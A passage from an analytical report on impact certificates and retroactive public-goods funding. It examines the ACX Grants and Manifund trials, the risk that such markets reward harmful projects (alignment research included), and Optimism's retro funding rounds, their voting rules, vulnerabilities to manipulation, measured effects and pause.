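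That summer, in Astral Codex Ten's *Apply For An ACX Grant 2025* (2025), Alexander admitted that he had forgotten about the certificates until Chen reminded him, and gave participants a form for requesting payment. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) announced 42 new grants in October, but Alexander wrote that he had not got to the certificates yet and would announce those purchases once they happened.

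There is no public record that they did, or that any of the other four funders has paid. *Which of the following ACX Grants Impact Certificates will be bought back*, a Manifold betting question due to close once the major funds had announced their decisions, was still open in September 2025. Small payments may have gone unannounced, but more than two and a half years after the round opened, investors have no visible return. Anyone who judges by the 2024 round would assume a far higher risk of non-payment than the theory project could bear.

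### Manifund's change of view

At the end of 2023, before most of this, Manifund rated its certificate work 7 out of 10. It thought the system worked as intended but did not yet meet a clear demand. That year it sent $45,000 to 34 certificates and about $2 million to ordinary grants. It considered retroactive funders the hardest people to recruit, because most donors think about paying for future work. Good investors were also hard to find, since they have to do the job that grant evaluators do elsewhere. Investors had rarely looked for promising projects or helped them along, although the theory predicts that they will.

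A few months later, with the Community Fund finished and the 2024 investments made, Manifund was less enthusiastic. It had still found no case in which certificates led to better funding decisions.

Chen's 2026 account, *What happened to impact markets?*, begins with a conference where he proposed a session on the future of impact markets. Paul Christiano and Alexander were among the conference's speakers, but nobody signed up. Chen attributes Manifund's disappointment with small tests to the cost of coordination and the shortage of people with the skills of a good start-up investor. The arithmetic supports this explanation. A 20% return on a $500 investment is $100, which pays for perhaps an hour or two of a professional's time, less than it takes to judge a research proposal properly. The same return on $5 million would pay for a full-time team.

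Even so, Chen calls impact markets "the best system we know of to coordinate philanthropy at scale". He argues by analogy with the technology industry, where markets coordinate trillions of dollars and tens of thousands of people. He also hopes that language models will make unusual assets cheaper to price, and thinks the money now flowing from AI into philanthropy makes this a good time to revisit impact markets. When a forum reader found this hard to reconcile with the gloomy opening of *What happened to impact markets?*, Chen replied that he had meant to convey both other people's pessimism and Manifund's optimism, and that Manifund was not going "full steam ahead" on impact markets for now.

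Another reader objected that most of the rewarded work would have happened anyway, and argued that a prize gives little incentive unless people are certain that good work will earn it. The reader suggested three remedies, and Chen thought they were all reasonable.

The first was to limit a market to a narrow group, such as graduates of one fellowship. Chen answered that a market this narrow starts to become a prize, whereas he hopes for a single system that rewards good work in every cause. The second was to give the best grantees extra money to use as they like. He thought Coefficient Giving was already moving this way with its very large grants to Resolution and Redwood Research, though ideally a project's early funders would get their money back too. The third was to pay generously for large amounts of work that people had finished before applying. He wrote that Manifund had never done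 this on a large scale and had little money of its own for it.

Chen's replies address the remedies but do not answer the two objections, and the trials support both objections to some degree. The Base Rate Times and the best Community Fund projects went ahead without investors' money, though the hope of a prize may have encouraged the Community Fund projects. The 2024 round is an example of uncertain payment.

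### What the trials can support

The best-supported finding is that investors are scarce. This held in the 2023 and 2024 rounds and in the essay contests, whether Manifund admitted only wealthy people, opened the market to everyone or handed out money to invest. The trials also provide little evidence that the mechanism saves evaluators time. The first round needed five judges for projects that had raised an average of about $1,800 each, the Community Fund's judges lost interest, and the 2024 projects were still waiting for a verdict in October 2025.

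The trials don't show whether investors choose better than grantmakers, because no round had a comparison group. The 2024 round had both grants and certificates, but investors could buy only what Alexander had rejected. A fair test would randomly split similar proposals between a grant panel and a market with equal budgets, then have judges value the results without knowing which had funded them. For alignment research, the judges might have to wait years before they could assess the work.

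Chen's claim about large markets rests on theory and analogy, since the three rounds together attracted perhaps $100,000 from investors. Certificates may fail at this size only because their fixed costs are too high. But a larger market would not by itself have solved the problem in 2024, when the listed funders together gave away at least $5 million a year and investors had staked only $50,000. The funders had enough money to pay, but the round lacked a binding commitment, an agreed way of valuing the results and someone whose job was to see that payments went out.

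Manifund now plans demonstrations with pretend money. It will publish its estimates of how much good different projects and funds do, and hopes donors will come to trust them. The demonstrations could show whether anyone can value such work convincingly, but not whether investors will risk real money or funders will pay them back.

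## Do these markets reward harmful gambles?

An investor who buys impact certificates can lose no more than the purchase price, however much damage the project does. Owen Cotton-Barratt and a co-author who posts as Ofer warned about this in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022), and thought Ryan Carey had probably pointed it out first. A certificate is worth nothing whether the project causes a disaster or has no effect, so investors have no financial reason to care about the difference. They may fund a project even if they all expect it to do more harm than good.

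### What the risky project would sell for

The risky project from the earlier examples has an even chance of doing $1 million of good or $2 million of harm, so on average it does $500,000 of harm. If a retroactive funder pays full value for good results, certificate holders collect $1 million half the time and nothing otherwise, or $500,000 on average. Investors who want a 20% return will therefore pay up to about $416,700 ($500,000 ÷ 1.2) for all the certificates.

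The same investors would pay $66,700 for the tool project and $120,600 for the theory project, so the worst of the three projects sells for the highest price. The size of the possible harm doesn't affect the price, so that project's certificates would still sell for $416,700 if the bad outcome were $2 billion of harm. The chance of success does matter, but investors would cover the $50,000 cost as long as they saw at least a 6% chance of success. At 6%, the project would do $1.82 million of harm on average.

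Ofer thought such projects would also take money from better ones. Suppose a funder sets aside $10 million to buy certificates in five years. Without the market, that money would have gone to projects the funder judged worthwhile in advance. Ofer tentatively expected the replacement projects to do harm on average, because ordinary funders had been unwilling to support them.

Some of those replacements would be good projects that funders had overlooked, as Ofer acknowledged, so the result depends on the mix. After costs, the tool project gains $30,000 on average, the theory project gains $200,000 and the risky project loses $550,000. A market that funded one of each would leave the world $320,000 worse off. If it funded tool and theory projects in equal numbers, it would need about five of these projects in total for each risky one to break even. When a commenter asked whether the costs exceeded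 the benefits, Ofer gave reasons for thinking so but no estimate.

### Why alignment research is exposed

Because alignment research can also speed up AI development, a project may do a great deal of good or harm. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt also worried about dangerous machine-learning experiments, publicity for hazardous information and fiercer competition between AI companies.

Ofer's example was a forum post containing a transformative insight into how to build advanced AI. A start-up can already raise money for AI research, but it is hard to get rich by publishing a post, and an impact market could change that. Ofer was confident that almost all alignment researchers would think such a post, if it proved transformative, had more than a 10% chance of being extremely harmful.

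Ofer also imagined that everyone in effective altruism had expected OpenAI to do more harm than good when it was founded. Its certificates could still have sold for $100 million if investors saw a 10% chance that a later funder would pay $1 billion for them.

Markets could also speed up AI by accident. In a discussion under *being an individual alignment grantmaker*, one person designing impact markets expected current designs to make the alignment problem worse on balance. AI progress depends heavily on shared knowledge and free software, which are public goods, so a market that rewards public goods would fund them. Drescher gave the example of cchardet, a small program that detects how a web page encodes its text. If developers use it to prepare training data, a funder who rewards useful free software may speed up AI development. But Drescher added that much AI research is already profitable,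 so impact markets might do little harm beyond what ordinary investment does. The designer later conceded that AI companies share so much that few public goods in AI may lack funding.

In an ACX Grants announcement reposted as *impact market*, Alexander mentioned the concern about projects that might do severe harm. He also wrote that AI safety proposals were more likely than others to end up on the market, partly because he had potential conflicts of interest in funding them himself. Investors bought little or none of this research, so the 2024 round did not test whether the concern was justified.

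### Companies, grants and prizes

One commenter objected that ordinary companies have the same problem. Their shareholders also lose no more than their stake, and lawmakers allow this partly because people would otherwise invest too little in new ventures. If the risky project were a company with $50,000, the people it harmed could sue, but they would recover only a small part of their $2 million loss.

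The critics answered that a start-up usually grows if its product works and stops if it doesn't, and that people it harms can sue. They were more worried about actions whose effects last even if nobody repeats them, such as publishing dangerous information. They also expected impact markets to pay for things that no company can sell, such as an aggressive campaign to recruit people into effective altruism.

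Ordinary grants can also fund harmful gambles, because a project needs only one funder who overestimates it. But that funder has to believe the project is worth doing, so a grantmaker who knew the odds of the risky project would turn it down, while an investor who knew them would buy.

Prizes are a closer comparison. Drescher's team pointed out that anyone with money and a large Twitter following can already promise a reward for almost anything, and that long-running prizes don't seem to cause catastrophes routinely. Ofer replied that this was no reason to launch another mechanism, and that most people who would use an impact market wouldn't otherwise offer such rewards on Twitter. Certificates also remove a practical limit on prizes, because a reckless team that lacks $50,000 can raise it from investors.

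### Refusing to pay for reckless work

In *Impact Markets*, Alexander suggested that funders consider how dangerous a project was when it began, or that marketplaces refuse to list especially dangerous projects. He thought spotting possible harm was somewhat easier than predicting success. He described the first suggestion as Ofer and Cotton-Barratt's conclusion, although they had argued against relying on it.

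Drescher turned the idea into a rule called attributed impact. The funder values a project at its expected value when it began or the value it turned out to have, whichever is lower. The risky project had an expected value of −$500,000 at the start, so the funder pays nothing even if it succeeds. Investors who believe the funder will stick to the rule have no reason to back the project.

Taken literally, the rule would also stop good long shots. The theory project is worth $3 million if it succeeds, but its expected value at the start is $300,000, so a successful team would get only $300,000. Investors who want a 20% annual return would pay about $12,000 for a one-in-ten chance of that payment after five years, but the project costs $100,000. The tool project would still be funded, raising about $53,300. To fund both projects, the funder could use the early estimate only to decide whether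 a project deserves payment, and then pay full value for the result.

Even then, the funder has to estimate the project's initial odds after seeing it succeed. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt expected hindsight bias to make successful gambles look safer than they were. The risky project would be worth doing if its chance of success were at least about 68%. A funder who remembers the real 50% as 70% will pay for it, and investors who foresee that mistake will buy at the start.

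A team may also start with a safe plan and change it. Suppose the theorists are about to run out of time without a proof. Their certificates will be worthless without a dramatic result, so holders may gain if the team tries a dangerous experiment with a small chance of producing one. Drescher answered that each certificate should describe a specific piece of work, so that the experiment would need its own certificate. Ofer agreed that this would help. Describing the work in this way is easier for a paper than for a research organisation, whose plans may change several times before the funder pays.

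### Deposits, insurance and short selling

The commenter harsimony proposed that participants put down a deposit, which the funder destroys if the project does harm. For the risky project, a deposit of about $630,000 would remove investors' profit, assuming they get it back without interest after a success. That is much less than the $2 million of harm, because investors also count the cost of tying up their money.

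The same deposit would stop the tool project. Investors who want a 20% return would lose about $105,000 by tying up $630,000 for a year, far more than they could gain from the tool. The funder would have to set a different deposit for each project, which would require someone to estimate the possible harm in advance.

Other commenters suggested insurance, which would leave that estimate to insurers. The seller would buy a policy when the project started, and the insurer would pay for any harm that a trusted panel later found. A policy for the risky project would cost at least $1 million, since the project has an even chance of doing $2 million of harm, and nobody would fund it at that price. But no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe, and one with few assets could collect premiums and go bankrupt after the first large claim. Like the investors, it would keep its gains and leave others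 with the losses.

Short selling, or selling a borrowed certificate and hoping to buy it back for less, does much less to discourage harmful projects. In Ofer's example, a harmful project has a 10% chance of turning out well and earning $1 million, so its certificates are worth $100,000. Anyone who bets on a lower price will lose money on average, even if they are right that the project is harmful. Short sellers can profit only if they find evidence that changes what the funder will pay. Drescher hoped they would publish such evidence, and also wanted to reward people directly for exposing bad projects.

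### When one optimist is enough

Even people who want only to do good will start too many harmful projects if each of them can go ahead alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, called this the unilateralist's curse. In their model, N people each estimate the value of an action, and each goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Every estimate equals the true value V plus a random error. When V is negative, the chance that at least one person goes ahead is

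1 − F(−V)^N

Here F(−V) is the probability that one person's error is too small to make the action look good. If the errors follow a bell curve and the true value is one standard deviation below zero, a single person wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%.

Bostrom and his colleagues illustrated the problem with the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how it worked, and none disclosed it. Then staff at the *Progressive* magazine worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and his colleagues thought it was perhaps too soon to say whether publication did more harm than good, so the case is better evidence that one group's restraint can achieve little than that publication was harmful.

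The curse affects ordinary grants whenever several funders consider the same proposal. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt argued that certificates make it much worse, because investors can profit from uncertainty about the result as well as from disagreement among funders. With certificates, a project can go ahead even if nobody thinks it is a good idea.

Bostrom and colleagues suggested that people in this position share their evidence, or set themselves a higher bar before acting. In one version of their model, four people should each act only if their estimate of the action's value is at least one standard deviation above zero. That works for people who want the best result for everyone, but investors gain by finding the most optimistic funder.

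Ofer and Cotton-Barratt thought that launching an impact market was itself a gamble of this kind, since the founders might later sell certificates in their own work if the market succeeded and would lose little if it did harm. They wanted a weak consensus in the effective altruism community before any launch, and donors to pay the founders only in advance. Drescher's team replied that it had already launched its marketplace and didn't know how to measure consensus. It offered both critics seats on a committee that would screen projects.

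### One careful funder or an open market

Suppose that only one funder will ever buy certificates and that it refuses to pay for work that was reckless when it began. The risky project can still raise its $50,000 if investors think there is at least a 12% chance that the funder will mistakenly pay after a success. A careful funder with a public record of refusals could plausibly keep their estimate below 12%. Deposits can work because the funder decides who gets them back, and screening can work because nobody will buy an unlisted certificate.

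In an open market, anyone can become a retroactive funder. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt explained that a certificate's price depends on the most that any future funder will pay, so careful funders cannot lower it by refusing to buy. If investors think each of five funders has an independent 3% chance of paying for the risky project, they have a 14% chance of finding a buyer, which is enough to attract investment. Screening and deposits also fail if some funders buy on marketplaces with looser rules, because rejected certificates can be sold there. People might even sell certificates for recruiting new funders, whether careful or not. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt considered markets that allowed this especially dangerous.

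Drescher doubted that investors would stake much on a funder who might never appear, and compared such investors to people who buy domain names very cheaply in the hope of reselling a few. Waiting does discourage small gambles. If investors expected to wait ten years for a buyer, they would need a 62% chance of finding one to make the risky project worth funding. But if the same $50,000 could do a hundred times as much good or harm, a chance of less than 1% would be enough.

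Drescher's team could delete any certificate on its marketplace or shut the whole site down. In 2023 it gave up tradable certificates, for reasons unrelated to harmful gambles. Drescher (2023), in *A Fresh FAQ on GiveWiki and Impact Markets Generally*, blamed hesitant project founders, US securities law and a shortage of funders. The site that replaced the marketplace still rejects projects that look harmful. Manifund's 2024 round listed five possible buyers, and Ofer had warned that a trial with a small, fixed set of funders would not reveal the problem of harmful gambles.

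Having many independent funders protects investors if one funder drops out, but each new funder also gives a reckless project another chance to find a buyer. A market for alignment research would be safer with a few named funders who commit their money in advance and agree on what none of them will buy.

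## What did the largest trial of retroactive funding show?

Investors in impact certificates need a named funder with money set aside in advance, and Optimism came close to being one. When the cryptocurrency network issued its token, OP, it reserved a fifth of the supply, about 859 million tokens, to reward useful work after people had done it. It ran six rounds of awards between 2021 and 2024 and a monthly programme in 2025. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first four rounds gave out more than $100 million. Although the money went to people who write software for cryptocurrency networks, teach others to use them or help to govern them, the rounds were a large practical test of Vitalik Buterin's premise that people agree more easily on what was useful than on what will be useful.

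### From judging projects to choosing formulas

Optimism left the decisions to selected voters called badgeholders, who each had one vote regardless of how many tokens they owned. For the second round, Optimism brought back 14 voters from the first and picked 21 itself, OP token holders elected 10, and these 45 nominated 29 more, according to Optimism's *RetroPGF2* (2023).

| Round | Awards | Voters | What the voters did |
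|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2021 | $1M | 22 | Divided votes among projects (quadratic rule) |
| 2, 2023 | 10M OP | 69 | Divided votes among projects (mean rule) |
| 3, 2023–24 | 30M OP | 145 | Divided votes among projects (median rule) |
| 4, 2024 | 10M OP | 108 | Weighted 16 metrics (median rule) |
| 5, 2024 | 8M OP | 111 | Rated projects in one assigned category (median rule) |
| 6, 2024 | 2.4M OP | 138 | Rated governance projects in one assigned category |
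| Season 7, 2025 | 16M OP budgeted | About 150 eligible | Chose between scoring formulas |

Buterin's *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1* (2021) reports 22 voters in the first round, while Optimism's *RetroPGF Round 1* mentions 24 badgeholders. The voters funded 58 of the 76 nominated projects, and the median award was $14,670.

In the second round, all 195 projects received something, and projects with an extremely high impact got little more than those with a moderate one. Many recipients were surprised to be paid, so Optimism concluded that the promise of awards was not yet motivating anyone. But the awards began to influence a few developers in ways they disliked. After Optimism listed the people behind one Ethereum upgrade and gave each a share, one developer asked whether he should now choose his tasks according to what Optimism found interesting.

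The third round overwhelmed the voters. Optimism's *RetroPGF 3* (2024) reports that 1,594 people and projects applied, reviewers rejected 967 for breaking the rules, and 643 reached the ballot. Carl Cervone, a co-founder of Open Source Observer, which measures the use of open-source software, analysed the anonymised votes in *Opening the RetroPGF ballot box* (2024) and found that the average voter voted on about 200 projects. The median voter spent 16 hours on the whole round, which leaves less than five minutes for each of 200 projects.

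With so little time, voters relied on reputation and on each other. A project needed at least 17 votes to receive anything, so applicants sent voters private messages. In one small poll, voters reported receiving more than 15 each. Some voters called the result a popularity contest. Optimism also let voters publish lists of suggested awards so that others could draw on their expertise, but most of the popular lists gave no clear reasons, and a few voters used theirs to promote their own projects. One voter thought the lists almost certainly led to group-think. Cervone found that well-known projects received higher median votes, and worried that the rounds could lead people to back whatever they expect others to back.

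The awards favoured small applicants. The top recipient, a group of more than 100 full-time Ethereum developers, got 660,000 OP, or about 6,000 OP per developer, while the 112 individuals who applied alone averaged about 15,000 OP. The 20% of projects that earned Optimism the most in fees received only 5% of the awards.

For the fourth round, Optimism therefore asked voters what kinds of usefulness to reward, then used data to calculate the awards. Open Source Observer scored every project on 16 metrics, such as the transaction fees its users paid and the number of new users it attracted. Voters picked the metrics they cared about and gave each a weight, and the voting software showed how much every project would receive under those weights. According to the voters' manual, Optimism's *Retro Funding 4* (2024), each project's official award was the median of those amounts across all voters,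 with a maximum of 500,000 OP and a minimum of 1,000.

According to Optimism's review of the round, also called *Retro Funding 4*, voting now took an average of two hours, and 71% of voters surveyed thought using the metrics was more accurate than reviewing projects. The top fifth of applicants received about 70% of the money. The median award fell from 45,000 OP to 13,000 OP, partly because the round was smaller.

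Counting users made the awards more systematic, but voters still disagreed about what to count. In *Opening up the ballot box again (RF4 edition)*, Cervone found three groups among the 108 ballots. About a quarter of voters put nearly half their weight on transaction fees. If everyone had voted as they did, a project in the top 10% would have received 16 times as much as the median project. Just over a fifth preferred a flatter distribution, and under their ballots it would have received 6 times as much. The actual figure was 9 times. Some voters chose logarithmic metrics without clearly understanding that these turn a tenfold difference in use into a modest difference in money. Others suggested that voters could pick the projects they liked and then choose weights that would reward them.

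The fifth round went back to projects, but gave each voter one category of 20 to 30 to rate. To test whether experts vote differently, Optimism invited 27 outside experts and used voters' programming records to classify 29 of the 84 regular voters as experts too. Cervone's *Opening up the ballot box (RF5 edition)* reports that 80% of voters gave something to every project in their category, and that awards were more evenly spread than in any earlier round. The top project got 235,000 OP and the lowest 37,000. Experts made somewhat sharper distinctions between projects. If only they had voted, go-ethereum, a program that many computers use to run the Ethereum network, would have received 146,000 OP more.

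Applicants also had a reason to split their work into separate applications. Upnode had received 62,000 OP in the third round and now received 285,000 OP for three applications. It may have done more work between rounds, but Cervone thought that a flat distribution predictably rewards splitting.

The sixth round, which funded work on Optimism's own governance, showed how much visibility mattered. Open Source Observer submitted its reports and its data infrastructure separately. The reports received 88,000 OP, the highest award of the round, while the infrastructure received 36,000 OP, although the infrastructure had taken far more work. *Opening up the ballot box (RF6 edition)* (Cervone, 2024) counts this as a fault of the system.

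In 2025, for its Season 7 programme, Optimism tried to take individual projects out of the vote by having voters choose between formulas that would calculate monthly awards from usage data. The candidates for rewarding applications, listed by Goverland, included one that favoured large established projects, one that favoured fast growth and one meant to balance growth with keeping users. Voters found the choice too abstract, and many picked the formula under which their favourite projects did best. Optimism dropped the vote and handed the formulas to Open Source Observer, according to Optimism's *Evolution of Retro Funding in Season 8*. Recipients much preferred small monthly payments to large rare ones.

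### Three ways to count the same ballot

Suppose three voters each have 100 tokens to divide among three finished projects: a code library, a beginner's guide and a search tool. Ana gives all 100 to the library. Ben and Chloe each give 50 to the guide and 50 to the search tool, and leave the library blank. The funder turns the votes into a score for each project and divides the money in proportion to the scores.

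Under the mean rule, the score is the average vote. Every project has 100 tokens in total, so each gets a third.

The quadratic rule adds up the square roots of the votes. The library scores √100 = 10, and the other two each score √50 + √50, or about 14.1, so the library gets 26% of the money and the others get 37% each. Like quadratic funding, the rule favours projects with several supporters.

The median rule uses the middle vote. If blanks count as zeros, the library's votes are 100, 0 and 0, so its median is 0 and it gets nothing. If blanks don't count, its only vote is 100, the other two projects have medians of 50, and the library gets half the money. Optimism ignored blanks in the third round, so without the minimum of 17 votes, one voter could have won a project a large award.

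### Trading votes and casting tiny ones

Ben and Chloe's matching ballots could be the result of a deal. Suppose Ben cares only about the guide and Chloe only about the search tool. If they vote honestly, each gives 100 tokens to one project, all three projects score 10 under the quadratic rule, and each project gets a third of the money. If Ben and Chloe each give half their tokens to the other's project instead, the guide and the search tool both score 14.1, and the library gets less.

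An even swap raises each project's score by a factor of √2, or about 41%. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* that this is the best deal the pair can make. If T tokens go to a project and one voter supplies p of them, the score is √p + √(T − p), which is highest when p is half of T. The same swap gains the pair nothing under the mean rule. Under the median rule, if blanks don't count, it cuts each trader's project from a third of the money to a quarter.

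The deal depends on trust. If Chloe keeps her side and Ben secretly gives all 100 tokens to the guide, the guide scores 17.1. Yu and colleagues therefore expected vote-trading mainly among people who will vote together again, and suggested changing the voters often. But this would also remove experienced voters, and few people may be able to judge technical work. Public ballots, which Optimism used in the fourth round, would let traders check on each other.

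A different weakness of the median rule is that one vote can sharply lower a project's score. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a project has four votes of 0 and four of 100, so both its mean and its median are 50. One more vote of 0 lowers the mean to 44.4 and the median to 0. Opponents can lower the median this way for any project with a big gap between its high and low votes, and a vote of a few tokens has nearly the same effect as a zero.

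The same trick works on a mean that ignores blanks, but it lowers the score less. If n people have voted for a project and k opponents add tiny votes, the mean falls to n ÷ (n + k) of its earlier value, so ten opponents would cut the score of a project with 40 supporters by a fifth. Counting blanks as zeros prevents this under the mean rule, but under the median rule it would give a score of zero to projects that only a few specialists vote on, as it did to Ana's library.

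Votes of this kind changed awards in the third round. Cervone analysed 21,813 votes, of which 788 were zeros. The zeros cost projects an average of about 2,000 OP each. A single zero cost the programming language Solidity 35,000 OP, although more than 100 other people had voted for it. The security platform Immunefi's median would have been 165,000 OP with five zeros, but a sixth lowered it to 130,000 OP. Another project received six zeros among its 40 votes and lost only 10,000 OP.

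Much of the damage did not require voters to act in bad faith. For example, Modular Crypto received 18 votes above 25,000 OP, but 31 smaller votes pulled its median down. Voters who mildly liked a project could help it reach the 17-vote minimum, but after that their small votes were likely to reduce its award. Cervone chose not to look for collusion, so the analysis shows that this weakness affected awards but not whether anyone exploited it.

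### Which rule resists manipulation best?

Researchers have simulated funding rounds to compare the rules, and their recommendations conflict. Yu and colleagues, one of whom had a grant from the Optimism Foundation, simulated 10,000 rounds with 133 voters and 374 projects. They scored each rule by how much an attack changed the awards, with 0 meaning no change. When a few voters colluded, the quadratic rule scored under 0.02, the median rule up to 0.07 and the mean rule up to 0.5. When projects organised their supporters, the quadratic rule scored about 0.25 and the other two more than 9,000. Yu and colleagues tentatively recommended the quadratic rule.

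Some of the gap reflects stronger attacks on the mean and median rules. Under those rules, supporters put nearly all their tokens on a favoured project and a tiny amount on all the rest, whereas under the quadratic rule they split their tokens evenly between favoured projects. A fair comparison would need to find the best attack on each rule.

Briman and colleagues preferred the majoritarian phantom rule, which Optimism has never used. It is based on the median but fixes a technical flaw. The medians of several projects rarely add up to 100% of the budget, so the funder has to scale them up or down, and voters can exploit the scaling by exaggerating. The phantom rule adds imaginary votes to every project, one more than there are real voters. These votes all start at zero and rise to 100% one at a time, and the process stops when the medians add up to exactly 100%.

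If Ana, Ben and Chloe vote honestly and each gives 100 tokens to a different project, the median of the real votes for every project is 0. The rule moves the imaginary votes until each median reaches a third, so the projects share the money equally. Under this rule, no voter acting alone can bring the result closer to their own wishes by voting dishonestly. In the simulations, the rule also made bribery more expensive than the other rules did and limited how much a single voter could change the result.

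Pairs of voters can still gain by trading. If Ben and Chloe trade half their tokens, the medians become 0, 50 and 50, which already add up to 100, and Ana's library gets nothing. Ben and Chloe gain much more from this trade than under the quadratic rule, which gave them only 37% each. They are two of only three voters, and two out of 100 would achieve far less. But a majority could shut out a minority under this rule even without a deal. Briman and colleagues list this as a drawback, since the rule doesn't guarantee a group of voters a share of the money in proportion to its size.

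Another test measured how closely each rule's awards matched the "ground truth", meaning the award each project deserved. The phantom rule came third, behind the quadratic and mean rules, and its differences from the median rules were mostly small and not statistically significant.

This test also simulated the correct allocation. The program drew a random division of the money, the "base vote", and made each ballot half base vote and half random noise, drawn separately for each voter. A rule scored well if it recovered the base vote, and the test used no measurement of what any project had achieved. Because the voters' errors were independent, combining many ballots cancels much of the noise. Real voters tend to share errors, such as a preference for visible work, and none of these counting rules would remove a bias that most ballots share.

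Their description of the fourth round is also partly wrong. They say 108 voters divided 8 million OP among 229 projects under a capped median rule. Optimism's *Retro Funding Round 4* confirms the median and the 108 voters, out of 133 who could have taken part, but puts the sum at 10 million OP. Eight million was the budget of the fifth round. More importantly, voters in the fourth round weighted metrics rather than voting on projects, so they could take money from one project only by also taking it from others that did well on the same metric. The simulated bribes, which move tokens directly from one project to another, were therefore impossible in that round. They are a better guide to rounds in which people voted on projects.

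### Did the awards change what people built?

A fair award is of limited use if recipients would have done the same work anyway. Cervone's *What's been the impact of Retro Funding so far?*, the first study to look for effects, followed 315 open-source projects from the third round. Over a year, the number of full-time developers on these projects grew by 13.9%, while the number on 852 similar projects that had never received an award fell by 0.4%.

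Cervone warned against treating the difference of about 14 percentage points as an effect of the money. In the same study, another 176 projects that first applied in the fourth round had grown their developer numbers by 18% before Optimism had paid them anything. Growing projects seem more likely to apply and to win votes. The year also began in May 2023, about eight months before the third round's awards, so much of the growth could not have come from spending them.

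Some projects did respond to the application rules. More than 50 made their code public to qualify for the fourth round, though perhaps only for as long as they needed to. In a survey, 41% of that round's recipients said they hadn't applied before because they didn't know Optimism rewarded their kind of work, so the hope of an award could not have influenced them while they were building.

Cervone's *Early experiments with synthetic controls and causal inference* tried a better comparison. A synthetic control is a weighted mixture of unfunded groups, with the weights chosen so that the mixture matches the funded group's history. Any gap that opens between the two after the payment is an estimate of the payment's effect. By this method, the third round's recipients had about 150 to 200 more monthly active developers than they would have had without the awards. Even if the awards caused the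 whole gap, the 30 million OP round cost 150,000 to 200,000 OP per extra developer, though some of the money presumably paid for other benefits.

The method assumes that nothing else affected the funded projects differently from the mixture. If voters had picked projects that were about to grow, the gap would include their skill at picking. Optimism's *Lessons in Causality* compares this mistake to giving elite athletes apples before a race and crediting the apples for their speed. It argues that random trials are seldom feasible because programmes affect the whole network at once, but this is less convincing for awards to individual projects. Optimism could have paid a randomly chosen half of the borderline applicants and compared the two halves later. It could also have compared projects just above and below the third round's minimum of 17 votes. Those with 16 votes got nothing and were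 probably much like those with 17, although lobbying for the last few votes would make the comparison less reliable.

Open Source Observer had a stake in the program it was judging. It had received 128,000 OP in the third round and 124,000 in the sixth, and it ran the formulas for Season 7. Cervone repeated that correlation is not causation and published the code, which makes the studies easier to check but not conclusive.

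Optimism and Open Source Observer then reviewed a range of programmes from Season 7, but not internal spending such as grants to individual networks. The season's goal was to increase the money that users deposit in applications on Optimism's family of networks. Optimism's *S7 ROI Summary & Learnings* describes retroactive awards as especially hard to reduce to that or any other single measure. The reviewers couldn't separate the effect of one programme from another, and they left out the cost of running them. Optimism judged the return unclear and drastically cut the next season's budgets.

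### Why Optimism stopped

The cut followed a public argument in July 2025. Optimism's Budget Board, an advisory group, first proposed 87 million OP for the following year, almost twice the previous year's spending. Its formula raised the award budget partly because the token had lost value. A week later the board proposed 20 million for one season, and it finally proposed no more than 5 million, compared with 16 million in Season 7, according to its *Budget Board Proposal for Retro Funding for Season 8*.

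GFX Labs, which takes part in Optimism's governance, had objected that the programme hadn't consistently shown good value and that years of awards had attracted projects that exploited it. It thought supporters should have to prove that the awards did more good than destroying the tokens, which would raise the value of the rest. One contributor, writing in a personal capacity, proposed the 5 million because the market was down and each token bought less, the effect of rewarding past work was hard to measure, and Optimism was rethinking how it allocated money in general. They argued against stopping completely because recipients valued consistency and momentum would be hard to regain.

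Optimism paused the programme anyway. The Optimism Foundation's *S8 Retro Funding Mission* (2025) records that voters approved up to 1.35 million OP of the new budget for application developers at the end of July, but no new round began. In August 2026, Optimism's *Collective Year 4 Budget Update and Year 5 Budget Outlook* (2026) described the programme as paused. Optimism had committed 81.4 million of the 859 million OP, or 9.5%, and forecast no awards between May 2026 and April 2027. The 81.4 million may include 5 million that nobody received, because rounds two to six and the Season 7 budget add up to 76.4 million, and the difference equals the budget for the season that never started.

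Some of the reasons had nothing to do with retroactive funding. In January 2026 Optimism launched a business selling its technology to banks, exchanges and other financial companies, and it now spends tokens mainly to win such customers and to increase traffic on its main network. New token commitments across all programmes fell by about a third in the year to April 2026. Optimism gave no free tokens to users, cut its ordinary grants, and began buying back its own tokens with up to half of its networks' revenue. A company with these priorities might have cut even a well-run award programme.

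The mechanism's own problems still mattered. The Season 7 review and the first big cut came about six months before the new business launched. A grants council that pays for work in advance kept a budget, though a smaller one, while retroactive awards fell to zero. Optimism also says it wants to evaluate its past awards before paying more. After nearly five years it couldn't show what they had achieved, which made them easy to cut when money got tighter. But weak evidence doesn't show that the awards had no effect, and the programme could resume, since Optimism still describes the other 777.6 million OP as preserved for future awards.

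### Would it work for alignment research?

The lessons about voting apply fairly directly to alignment research, because they depend on the ballots and not on what people are voting about. Voters in a retroactive fund for alignment research could also trade votes or lower a rival's median. Conflicts of interest would probably be harder to avoid, because alignment research is a much smaller field than cryptocurrency software. Even there, Optimism noticed in its third round that experts in a subject usually work on projects competing for the money.

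Optimism's use of metrics to relieve overworked voters carries over least to alignment research. The metrics worked because a public ledger records every transaction and fee, and because software lists the other software it depends on. A tool for inspecting AI models might have users who can be counted in a similar way. But a theorem about debate has no users to count, and neither does an experiment whose main result is that a promising idea fails. Citations can be counted, but they measure attention, and the sixth round showed how easily attention can differ from value.

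The category closest to alignment research was research and development on Optimism's own software, funded in the fifth round. Awards were spread more evenly there than in either of the other categories, and experts and non-experts voted more alike. Cervone had expected a few breakthroughs to take most of the money. He suspected that even the experts struggled to tell the projects apart, although they were judging finished technical work in their own field and had only 20 to 30 projects each. Buterin's premise may hold for a widely used program but fail for research whose importance nobody can see yet.

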